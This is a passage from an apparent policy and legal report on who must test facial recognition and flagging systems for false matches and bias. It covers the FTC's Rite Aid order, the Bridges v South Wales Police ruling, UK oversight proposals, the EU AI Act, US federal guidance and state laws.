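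The order runs until at least March 2044 and also covers Rite Aid's "successors and assigns". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the rival chain CVS now runs 63 former Rite Aid and Bartell Drugs stores and has taken over prescription files from 626 pharmacies. The order does not specify whether buying some of the stores and files makes a company a successor. Rite Aid's bankruptcy proceedings have continued, and Law360's *Under The Radar* mentions a trustee appealing a ruling on antitrust claims, but Rite Aid no longer has shops where it could scan customers.

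Other retailers can object that the order does not bind them. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court tested the evidence or the FTC's argument that the practice was unfair. Rite Aid was also in a weak position to resist, because it was bankrupt and the FTC was accusing it of breaking an earlier order on data security. A competitor that has never agreed to annual tests is bound only by Section 5, and the FTC would have to show that the competitor's own practices were unfair.

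Still, other companies could learn from the case what the FTC expected at the time. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC said that the action showed "the need to test, assess, and monitor" such systems and their performance in real-world settings. It had already warned companies in May 2023, when it adopted a policy statement on biometric technology. Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies* (2023) explains that the statement listed factors the agency would consider under Section 5. Retailers that skipped testing after that had reason to expect that they might be investigated.

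### How the FTC's position has changed

All three commissioners who voted for the Rite Aid settlement have left the Commission. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, President Trump fired two of them, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, in March 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that he had the power to do so. As of August 2026, the Commission had only two members, both Republicans.

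In December 2025 the new Commission set aside a 2024 settlement order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC concluded that the facts alleged did not amount to a violation of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision was the first result of a government plan that directs the agency to review all its final orders, so the Rite Aid order could in principle also be set aside.

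The case against Rite Aid is stronger, however. Lawyers quoted by CFO Dive read the Rytr decision as requiring concrete facts about unfair or deceptive practices rather than hypothetical misuse by others, and add that the FTC says it can still act on "demonstrable consumer harm". The Rite Aid complaint describes thousands of recorded false alerts and specific people whom staff searched or threw out.

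The FTC would now find it harder to bring a case against a shop that has just installed an untested system but has not yet accused anyone. Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the agency does not legally have to wait for a victim. But if the FTC in practice wants to see harm first, it will usually enforce a duty to test before use only after the system has hurt someone.

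The FTC continues to pursue deception involving AI. In August 2026 it finalised $930,000 in penalties against Cox Media Group and two other firms over their advertising claims (Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer, 2026). It has also proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026). These steps do little for the customers of a shop that makes no claims about its cameras.

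The agency has retreated furthest on discrimination. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims, which concern practices that apply to everyone but harm some groups more than others. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the FTC also gave up its earlier position that discrimination can count as an unfair practice under Section 5. American Banker reports that the FTC stopped enforcing three settlements with car dealers as a result, but the Rite Aid order was not one of the three.

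The main claim against Rite Aid does not depend on discrimination, since a guard who wrongly throws out a customer harms her whatever her race. But the FTC is now unlikely to act against a shop merely for never checking whether its system wrongly flags Black customers more often. The new policy is not binding and does not override state law, and California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate-impact liability into their laws.

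## A duty to find out about bias: the South Wales Police judgment

A British police force can break the law by not checking whether its software wrongly flags one group more often than another. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality of opportunity. In the leading case on face recognition, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty, although nobody had shown that its software was biased.

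### How the case arose

South Wales Police used NeoFace Watch, facial recognition software made by NEC, on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. The software compared faces filmed by cameras on vans and poles with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said it had scanned him twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He challenged the force in court with support from the civil liberties organisation Liberty.

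Bridges lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 but won on appeal in August 2020. He won on the equality duty, on privacy and on the force's data protection assessment. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully. It did not ban the technology, because both sides agreed that a declaration was enough.

His complaint about bias concerned indirect discrimination, which is close to what American lawyers call disparate impact. The force had carried out an equality assessment in April 2017, just before it began its trial of the system. The force found nothing it thought needed further investigation, and it never did another assessment.

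### The court's argument

The judges' reasoning has six steps:

1. The equality duty applies before an authority adopts a policy and for as long as the policy continues.
2. The authority cannot delegate the duty.
3. If the authority lacks relevant information, it must take reasonable steps to get it.
4. Face recognition software can be biased by race or sex, so the force needed to find out whether its own software was.
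5. The vendor would not disclose the details of its training data, and the force had neither checked the software for bias itself nor arranged independent verification.
6. The force had therefore not done all that it reasonably could to fulfil the duty.

Both courts accepted that there was no evidence that NeoFace Watch was biased, but they disagreed about what to infer from this. The Divisional Court thought it gave Bridges' complaint "an air of unreality", because the force had no particular reason to suspect a problem. The Court of Appeal replied that this was "to put the cart before the horse", since the whole purpose of the duty is to stop authorities from inadvertently overlooking relevant information. Under the Divisional Court's approach, a force that had never checked for bias would be unlikely to find a reason to do so.

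The history of the duty supports the appeal judges' decision. Parliament created an earlier version in 2000, after the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police. Until then, the law had mainly dealt with people who could be shown to have discriminated. The new duty required public authorities to examine their own practices without waiting for someone to prove wrongdoing.

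Much of the evidence was about training data. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, explained that a system can make more errors for a group if the faces used to train it are unbalanced. He said that South Wales Police could not assess this without knowing what was in NEC's data. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, replied that the exact make-up of the data was commercially sensitive, but that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain did not think these assurances were enough to rule out bias.

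The judges declined to decide which expert was right. They pointed out that the force had obtained Roberts' statement only in response to the lawsuit, when the facial recognition trial had been running for about 18 months. NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", they wrote, but it did not enable the force to meet its own duty.

The appeal judges held that the duty is the same during a trial, and that it may be even more important then for an authority to gather information. The Divisional Court had thought it enough for the force to keep reviewing the results as its trial went on. The appeal judges' ruling matters for forces that are new to the technology, since they often start with what they call a trial.

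### Why the human check was not an answer

South Wales Police relied partly on the fact that no officer would stop anyone until at least two people, one of them a police officer, had decided to act on the match. The Divisional Court called this "an important failsafe".

The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that human checks on the software's matches were enough, mainly because the public sector equality duty is about how an authority reaches a decision. A good check might reduce the harm from biased software, but the force would still not know whether the software was biased. The court also pointed out that people make mistakes when identifying others, which is why trial judges warn juries about mistaken identification.

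A human check may also fail to remove bias because it can reduce errors by the same proportion for every group. In the earlier shop example, the false positive rate was 0.25 percent for one ethnic group and 0.0625 percent for everyone else. If a reviewer passes 30 percent of false alerts whatever the customer's ethnicity, the rates of wrongful approaches fall to about 0.075 and 0.019 percent. Far fewer people are wrongly accused, but members of the group are still four times as likely to be accused as everyone else. To remove the difference, the reviewer would have to pass only 7.5 percent of false alerts for that group while still passing 30 percent for everyone else. A force could not know that its reviewers were doing this unless it had measured errors by group.

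### Why the alert records could not show bias

The force's other answer was a set of statistics. One of its officers, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed the deployments after the 2017 Champions League final, up to June 2018, and said he had seen no bias by gender or ethnicity.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
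| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

These figures cannot show whether an innocent woman was more likely than an innocent man to trigger an alert. That comparison requires the false positive rate for each sex, which depends on how many innocent men and women passed the cameras. Nobody knew those numbers because the system immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert.

The missing numbers could reverse the conclusion. Suppose 100,000 innocent people had passed the cameras:

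| Share of women in the crowd | Women's false positive rate | Men's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.34% | 0.17% |
| 40% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 0.17% | 0.25% |

Each row of the table uses the same alert records but assumes a different proportion of women in the crowd. If a quarter of the crowd were women, an innocent woman would have been twice as likely as an innocent man to trigger an alert. If half were women, an innocent man would have been more likely to trigger one.

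Alerts for women were less reliable than alerts for men, with only 18 percent correct compared with 34 percent. This doesn't prove that the software was biased. If fewer wanted women than wanted men passed the cameras, a smaller share of the alerts for women would be correct even if the software treated the sexes equally. A number of the false alerts for women also involved mainly two individuals whose features were so generic that they matched unusually often (the vendor calls such a person a "lamb"). But an officer who receives an alert for a woman ought to know that it is probably wrong, and the force could have worked this out from its own records.

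The ethnicity figures were even less informative. Edgell classed 98 percent of the correct alerts and 98.5 percent of the false ones as "white north European", which leaves about five alerts for everyone else, three of them false. The software may have rarely misidentified people from other groups, or few of them may have walked past. The watchlist also affects the figures, because a list of mostly white people will tend to produce false matches with white passers-by. And software that often failed to recognise Black suspects would generate few alerts for Black people, so it could look fair in these records.

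### Deleting data and measuring bias

The deletion that made Edgell's figures inconclusive was a privacy safeguard. Keeping the data to check the software for bias would have meant storing the biometrics of hundreds of thousands of people who had walked past the cameras, the overwhelming majority of whom were of no interest to the police. The judges accepted that this safeguard prevented the force from having the missing information, but they still held that the software might have an inbuilt bias "which needs to be tested".

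However, a force may be able to measure bias while still protecting people's privacy. To calculate a false positive rate by sex, it needs to know how many men and women walked past, but not who they were. South Wales Police deleted the face data at once but kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days. Staff could have counted the men and women in a random sample of footage from each event and kept only the totals. A sample of 1,000 people would give the share of women to within about three percentage points, which is enough to tell a crowd that is a quarter women from one that is half women.

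Such a count would be rougher for ethnicity, because staff would have to guess it from people's appearance. Automating the count would mean running more software on everyone who passes, and that software might also make more mistakes for some groups. Sorting people by apparent race is intrusive even if nobody keeps the pictures, so a force would need to justify that as well.

A test with consenting volunteers, like the one the Rite Aid order requires, avoids most of these problems. The volunteers can state their own sex and ethnicity, and the force knows how many of them walked past.

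### How far the judgment reaches

The equality duty requires only reasonable enquiries and "does not require the impossible". However, NEC's refusal to open its model did not excuse South Wales Police, so the judgment gives little support to a force that blames its vendor for a failure to check. A force has more options before it signs a contract, when it can make test access a condition of the purchase, as the Rite Aid order requires for information, or choose another vendor. If it does neither, it will find it hard to claim later that checking was impossible.

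The judgment does not settle whether an outside test, without access to the training data, would be enough. Jain's evidence implies it would not, because he thought a proper assessment required the demographic make-up of the data. The judges also referred to the vendor's refusal to reveal details "so that it could be tested". But they did not adopt Jain's view, and they criticised the force for failing to satisfy itself "either directly or by way of independent verification", which suggests an outside test might be enough.

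That is the better reading, because software trained on equal numbers of men and women could still misidentify women more often than men, and software trained on unequal numbers could be equally accurate for both. Training data may help explain a bias, but error rates measured on people of known sex and ethnicity are more direct evidence of whether there is one.

The duty does not guarantee that the police will use fair software, either. An authority that has rigorously considered the effect on equality can decide how much weight to give it. Wilding and Boffey reported that British forces lobbied to keep using a search system they knew to be biased. Knowing about the bias would not satisfy the duty unless the forces also weighed it properly against the extra leads, but the duty alone does not require them to stop using the system. Someone harmed by the bias would usually need to rely on the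 separate ban on discrimination.

The duty covers public authorities and others carrying out public functions, so private shops are largely outside it. Discrimination law does apply to shops, but a customer who believes a camera system is biased against her has to bring evidence, and a shop that has never counted the system's errors by group has little to give her.

### Whether police now meet the duty

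The appeal judges hoped that every force planning to use face recognition would satisfy itself that it had done everything reasonable to avoid racial or gender bias. The UK government says that police have since acted on the court's findings. It told a parliamentary committee, according to Computer Weekly, that independent testing of the algorithms now ensures that forces satisfy the equality duty. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* reports that algorithms funded by the Home Office must be independently tested for bias, and that the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at the settings police were using.

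Independent tests are a clear improvement on what South Wales Police did, but they probably do not fulfil the duty on their own. A force cannot delegate the duty, so someone in the force has to consider whether the national results apply to its own software version, threshold, cameras and watchlists. The duty also continues after the test, so a force that changes the threshold has to consider this again. The Metropolitan Police describes its later court victory as a ruling that its policy complies with human rights law, so that case does not settle whether independent tests are enough.

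Essex Police had tested its live face recognition system, but with only one false alert up to 2025, it could not use results from live use to compare error rates between groups. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the force later paused live face recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. A continuing duty calls for this sort of response. The force also published University of Cambridge research on the system's accuracy and on who appears on its watchlists, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

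### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law rather than the equality duty, but the two overlap because data protection law requires police to handle personal data fairly and accurately. The ICO's first audit of police face recognition covered South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO was "encouraged" by its findings.

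The ICO was more critical in August 2026, when it published findings from five forces, summarised in Muncaster (2026), *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance*. It found some good practice but also inconsistent compliance, and said that "significant improvements are still needed". One area needing urgent attention was whether forces check that their systems are accurate and take steps to reduce the risk of bias. Others were senior oversight, staff training, record-keeping, and where forces get the images for searches after a crime and how long they keep them.

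Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports 107 recommendations, an average of about 21 per force. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO intends them to guide every force that uses face recognition. The recommendations are based on data protection law but are not themselves law.

An audit can give a force a good rating without finding that its software is fair. In Essex, the ICO reported a "reasonable" level of assurance for live face recognition, even though the force had paused it over possible bias. The auditors were examining how the force managed its data protection risks, and they noted that it had escalated the accuracy and bias risks to senior groups and was monitoring them. The public could easily mistake the rating for an assessment of the software itself.

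The five audits found better compliance for live face recognition than for searches after a crime, where there was already evidence of bias. In December 2025 a Home Office report revealed that the search algorithm was more likely, in some circumstances, to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in its results. The ICO asked for "urgent clarity" about this. Bridges' case was only about live cameras, but its reasoning applies equally to these searches because the equality duty covers both uses.

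### What the government has proposed

The government wants to replace the current mix of common law powers, statutes and guidance with a single framework. In December 2025, the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed specific rules and testing protocols to guard against bias. It also proposed a new oversight body, whose powers could include "setting standards to assure scientific validity", as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

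The government announced its plans for police use of face recognition on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), any technology used by law enforcement will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. Police will be able to use face recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. An independent watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

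The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the formal response to the consultation, extends the framework to other public bodies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the response calls for systems to be properly evaluated, based on sound science and subject to continuing review.

| Requirement | Status in November 2026 |
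|---|---|
| Public authorities must make reasonable enquiries about possible bias | Law, under the equality duty |
| Police must handle personal data fairly and assess the risks of using it | Law, under the Data Protection Act 2018 |
| Algorithms funded by the Home Office must have independent bias tests | Government policy |
| All such technology used by law enforcement must have independent bias tests | Proposed |
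| A watchdog can seek an injunction against a force | Proposed |
| Statutory codes of practice for police and for businesses | Proposed |

An explicit testing rule would be clearer than the equality duty. At present, a challenger has to persuade a court that a force could reasonably have done more. Under the proposed rule, it might be enough to show that no one had tested the system independently. But the rule will need to define what counts as a pass. The Court of Appeal referred to "unacceptable bias" without giving a figure, and the Home Office's announcement does not give one either.

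Any such definition needs to include the settings. The Home Office says that it has tested a new algorithm for searches after a crime and found it "without bias". The UK government was more careful in describing tests of the Idemia algorithm it had selected for the police, saying that the algorithm shows no significant demographic variation at some settings. It added that the police can consider changing the settings nationally. If police lower the threshold to get more leads, a result from the old threshold may no longer hold.

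In February, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, had asked for stricter control. His *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* recommended that high-risk activities need an independent regulator's approval in advance, with standards for scientific evaluation. The injunction described in the Home Office's announcement would come only after a force had failed to comply.

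Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the November plan but said it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he asked who will decide whether a technology works well enough to be acceptable, how national standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The framework is to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet laid before Parliament.

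He also asked how anyone will enforce the rules in the commercial sector. The government has promised a separate code for shops and other businesses that use face recognition against crime, but has not said whether it will make them test for bias.

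## How laws divide testing between vendor and deployer

The Rite Aid order came from a settlement, and the duty on British police comes from a general law against discrimination. Laws and guidance written specifically for AI or face recognition are more explicit about who has to test. The EU AI Act requires the vendor to test its system and the deployer to follow the vendor's instructions. US federal guidance requires the agency that uses a system to test it, even if the vendor reveals nothing about how it works. Washington State and Colorado require government agencies to use face recognition vendors that allow independent tests of their software.

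### Which flagging systems the EU AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026, gives examples. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

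| Flagging system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Face recognition in shops or on the street | Yes, where the law permits its use at all |
| Software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud | Yes |
| Software that watches students for cheating during exams | Yes |
| A bank's software for detecting financial fraud | Generally no |
| Gun detectors and gunshot detectors | No, according to the draft |
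| Software that scans pupils' messages for threats | Probably not |

The European Commission treats software that flags benefit claims for investigation as high-risk even if a case handler then decides whether there was fraud, because the flag alone can delay or suspend a payment. On that view, Michigan's MiDAS would have been high-risk in all its cases, including those it passed to an investigator. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor preparatory work, but *High risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles individuals.

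Banks face much lighter rules. Annex III covers software that scores people's creditworthiness but exempts software that detects financial fraud. The law enforcement category does not normally cover a bank's own monitoring either. A customer whose bank freezes their account after a false alert therefore gets none of the protection that a refused borrower gets. The police have a narrower exemption. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* places software that looks for suspicious patterns of transactions outside the high-risk category, unless it also assesses the personal characteristics of the people involved.

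The draft excludes weapon and gunshot detectors because they detect objects and sounds, not people. That distinction is hard to defend after Kenwood, where software designed to detect objects led police to handcuff a pupil. Vendors of these detectors would also have no duty under these rules to tell a school how often their products mistake harmless objects for guns.

It is less clear whether AI-writing detectors count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 56*, part of the Act's explanatory text, refers to detecting prohibited behaviour "during tests", which would cover a supervised exam but perhaps not an essay written at home. A university's detector might still be high-risk if its score affects the grade, because the Act's high-risk list also includes software that evaluates learning outcomes.

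### What the vendor must test and declare

Under Article 9 of the Act, the vendor of a high-risk system must test it before sale against measures and thresholds the vendor set in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer what accuracy to expect, how the vendor measured it and which known circumstances could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. South Wales Police had to get a statement from an NEC employee during a lawsuit to learn anything about possible bias. A European force should receive at least some of that information with the product.

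The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be or which measure the vendor must use. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services and found that the EU gives vendors substantial testing duties but leaves them important choices about measures and pass marks. An experiment in the same paper shows how much such choices can matter. Yorke had eight set-ups of one language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. The main set-up agreed with human coders on 69.6 percent of the questions. Counting only the questions on which all eight set-ups gave the same answer raised that figure to 79.0 percent without changing any answers.

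A face recognition vendor has similar room for choice. It could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.9 percent for the example shop's system, even though more than two thirds of the shop's alerts are wrong. The shop could estimate its own precision from the vendor's error rates, but the Act does not expressly require it to.

For most of the listed uses, the vendor also decides whether its own system complies. The exception is biometric systems, whose vendors need an assessment by an outside body unless they have followed official technical standards. Delays to those standards are one reason the EU has postponed the rules.

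### Two people must confirm a match

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in shops and streets. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, so a guard acting alone could not lawfully throw out a customer because of an alert.

A second reviewer improves precision only if the two people make different mistakes, and the rule does not require anyone to measure whether they do. The second review also rejects some correct alerts. If each reviewer in the example shop wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct alerts they see, the shop loses about a tenth of its correct alerts.

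The rule's formal requirements are also easy to meet. Under the Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can come from different organisations, one can be the system's operator, and automatic logs of their separate checks can be enough. A shop with one guard could therefore use a reviewer at the vendor's monitoring centre as the second person, much as Baltimore County did with Omnilert. The log would record that two people clicked "confirm", but not how carefully either of them looked.

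EU or national lawmakers who consider the two-person rule disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from it. Shops have no such exemption. A shop guard might then need a colleague's agreement to turn someone away, while a police officer with the power of arrest could act alone.

### What is left for the deployer

Article 26, reproduced as amended in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must use the system according to the instructions, put trained people with real authority in charge of it, and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. None of these duties requires the deployer to measure the system's error rate before switching it on.

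A deployer that controls the data going into a system has a duty that comes close to testing. It must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Rite Aid chose its own watchlist pictures, so its blurry photographs of video screens would probably have broken this rule. But a shop could comply by taking better pictures, without finding out how many of its alerts were false.

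Article 27 also requires an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so an ordinary shop doesn't have to do one. A police force must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. It must send the results to the regulator. A conscientious force would find it hard to describe the likely harm without estimating how many innocent people the system would flag, but the article does not require a number, and the force may draw on the vendor's information about risks.

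The 2026 amendments make bias testing easier by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Deployers must follow strict safeguards, including deleting the data afterwards. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. British police have such an obligation under the equality duty, so on this point the older and much vaguer British law requires more of the deployer.

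### When a deployer takes over the vendor's duties

Under Article 25, a deployer legally becomes the provider, with all of a provider's testing duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A university that turned a general chatbot into a tool for spotting cheating in exams would be giving it such a purpose. A police force that retrained face recognition software on its own custody photographs would probably have made a substantial modification.

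It is less clear whether changing the threshold counts as modifying the system. If the vendor tested a range of thresholds and the instructions allow all of them, a force that picks one is only using the product. If the force sets a threshold below that range, it has at least ignored the instructions, and a regulator could argue that it has also modified the system.

A deployer that becomes the provider gains rights against the original vendor. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The vendor can still protect its trade secrets, and it has none of these duties if it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Oddly, a police force that alters the software can demand access to test it,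 but one that uses it unchanged gets only the instructions unless it negotiates for more in its contract.

### The duties start in December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The new date for the uses listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027.

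Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. For example, if a supermarket installed a face recognition system in 2029 that had first gone on sale in 2026, neither the supermarket nor the vendor would have to follow the high-risk rules. The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to improve an old product, because redesigning the software to reduce false matches may bring it under the Act.

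Vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules will therefore cover face recognition for police by then, but they might never cover a shop's old system.

### US federal agencies must test without access

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, puts the testing duty on the deployer. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI used to identify criminal suspects is high-impact.

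Before an agency uses such a system, it must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use. If the vendor won't let the agency see the source code, model or data, the agency must test in another way. The memorandum gives two examples: the agency can send the system queries and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

Either method can measure how often a face recognition system is wrong. With the first, the agency controls the test. With the second, a vendor that knows the right answers could tune its system to them, so an agency would do better to send the pictures without the answers and mark the results itself.

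M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum that contained the same rule about testing without access. Unlike the EU's draft guidelines, M-24-10 also named gunshot detection among the law enforcement uses it presumed to affect people's rights. It required agencies to look for significant differences in how such systems treated demographic groups, and to reduce them. M-25-21 drops that separate duty, although agencies must still consider civil rights in a written impact assessment. An agency can now satisfy the testing rule with a single overall error rate, even if the rate for one group is much higher.

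An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the full requirements, whereas Britain's equality duty still applies to police trials.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the systems. An entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published that January, shows that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was already using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces with software from NEC. The agency classed the app as high-impact, but was still developing its monitoring and had not yet identified the app's potential impacts in an assessment. The entry does not prove a breach, because the deadline had not passed, but it does show that the agency gave officers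 face recognition before assessing its effects.

British practice is closer to the American approach than to the European one. Yorke found that the UK documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI. However, most of these documents are only guidance. OMB's memorandum is also limited, because it is an instruction from one part of government to others and does not bind state or local police, shops, schools or banks.

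### Washington and Colorado require an open door for testers

Washington's face recognition law, passed in 2020 and in force since July 2021, applies to state and local government agencies, including police. An agency that uses face recognition must require its vendor to provide an interface, or some other technical means, for "legitimate, independent, and reasonable" tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups, such as people of different races, ages or sexes. With such an interface, a researcher can send thousands of pairs of photographs to the software and record the scores it returns, without seeing the code.

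If independent tests find a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to draw up and carry out a plan to reduce it. In return, the testers must give the vendor their data and methods in enough detail for it to repeat the test. The vendor can choose the form of the interface and does not have to reveal proprietary data. Colorado's 2022 law on government use of face recognition includes a similar requirement.

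Under the other two approaches, the tester usually has a reason to want a good result, because the vendor wants to sell the product and the agency may already have paid for it. An outside researcher has neither interest. One thorough test could also serve every agency that uses the same version, so a small police department would not have to recruit hundreds of volunteers for its own test.

But the Washington law requires only that testing be possible. It does not name a tester, provide money or make an agency wait for independent results before using the software. It also exempts agencies from having to collect data for testing. A vendor can therefore meet its obligation by providing an interface for testing, even if no university or campaign group chooses to use it.

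The agency must also test the software in operational conditions before it uses face recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It must publish a report that covers the rate of false matches and explains how it will deal with independently measured error rates above 1 percent. The 1 percent threshold is a weak safeguard if it refers to errors per face scanned, because at that rate only about 4 percent of the example shop's alerts would be correct.

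Colorado also passed a general AI law in 2024, which divides the work differently again. As passed, it requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and how they evaluated it. Deployers have to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and check for discrimination. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text covers decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and essential government services, but does not list police decisions about suspects. It also exempts most anti-fraud software that doesn't use face recognition.

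### One police force under all three approaches

Suppose a police force licenses software that compares crime scene pictures with custody photographs. (The example uses a search after the event because the AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats.) The vendor tested the software on clear, front-facing photographs, and 95 percent of the names it returned were right. The force mostly has dark CCTV frames, for which only 60 percent of the names are right. Out of every 1,000 people the software names from those frames, 400 are the wrong person, while the vendor's test would lead the force to expect 50.

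Under the AI Act, the vendor must warn the force that poor lighting reduces accuracy, and the force must use suitable pictures. If the instructions set a clear minimum for picture quality, the force would have to reject many of its frames, which would remove most of the false matches. If the instructions only advise "good quality images", the force could keep using those frames and never learn that its figure was 60 percent.

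Under the American federal approach, the force would have to find out for itself. It could take 200 old cases in which other evidence had identified the culprit, and run the CCTV frames through the software. If the software were right 60 percent of the time, the force would expect about 120 correct names, give or take 14, far below the 190 that the vendor's figure implies. The test in operational conditions that Washington requires should reveal the same problem.

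The force's test would be much worse at detecting bias. Suppose 20 of the 200 culprits were women, and the software is right 60 percent of the time for men but 45 percent for women. The force would expect nine correct names for the women instead of twelve, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vendor or an independent tester could use thousands of photographs of women and measure the gap precisely. A local test and a large central test find different faults, so a force that relies on only one will miss some.

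| Fault | Vendor tests (EU) | Deployer tests (US federal) | Vendor opens the system (Washington) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV frames are too dark | Caught if the instructions set clear limits | Caught by the force's own test | Caught by the force's operational test |
| More errors for women | The vendor should find and declare it | Missed if the test includes few women | Caught if an independent tester looks |
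| Force lowers the threshold after testing | Caught if the instructions forbid it | Caught if the force tests again | Caught if someone tests the new setting |
| Officer treats the match as proof | The Act bars adverse decisions based on the match alone | Covered by rules on training and human oversight | The law bars using the match as the only grounds for arrest |

None of these tests would catch a custody photo that the force should have deleted. Only a check of the photo collection would find that fault.

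The AI Act also has a gap at the stage where most searches begin. Police normally need authorisation from a judge or similar authority to search recorded footage for a suspect, but not for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. A search to name an unknown burglar from a picture would usually fit that description, and this kind of search led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest.

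If the force arrests an innocent person, each approach also lets those involved blame someone else. Under the AI Act, the force can say that it followed the instructions, and the vendor can say that the force's pictures were worse than those it had tested. If the instructions are vague, both may be telling the truth. The vendor may also blame its own suppliers. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, show that companies that build products on another firm's general-purpose model can struggle to get the technical information they need to prove compliance, which weakens the deployer's oversight. Their example is recruitment software, but police systems can also combine one company's matching algorithm with another's product. The Act requires written agreements between such companies, and since the 2026 amendments regulators can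 fine those that fail to make them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue in the context of autonomous AI systems that disclosure duties of this kind do not solve the problem of responsibility being split among many parties.

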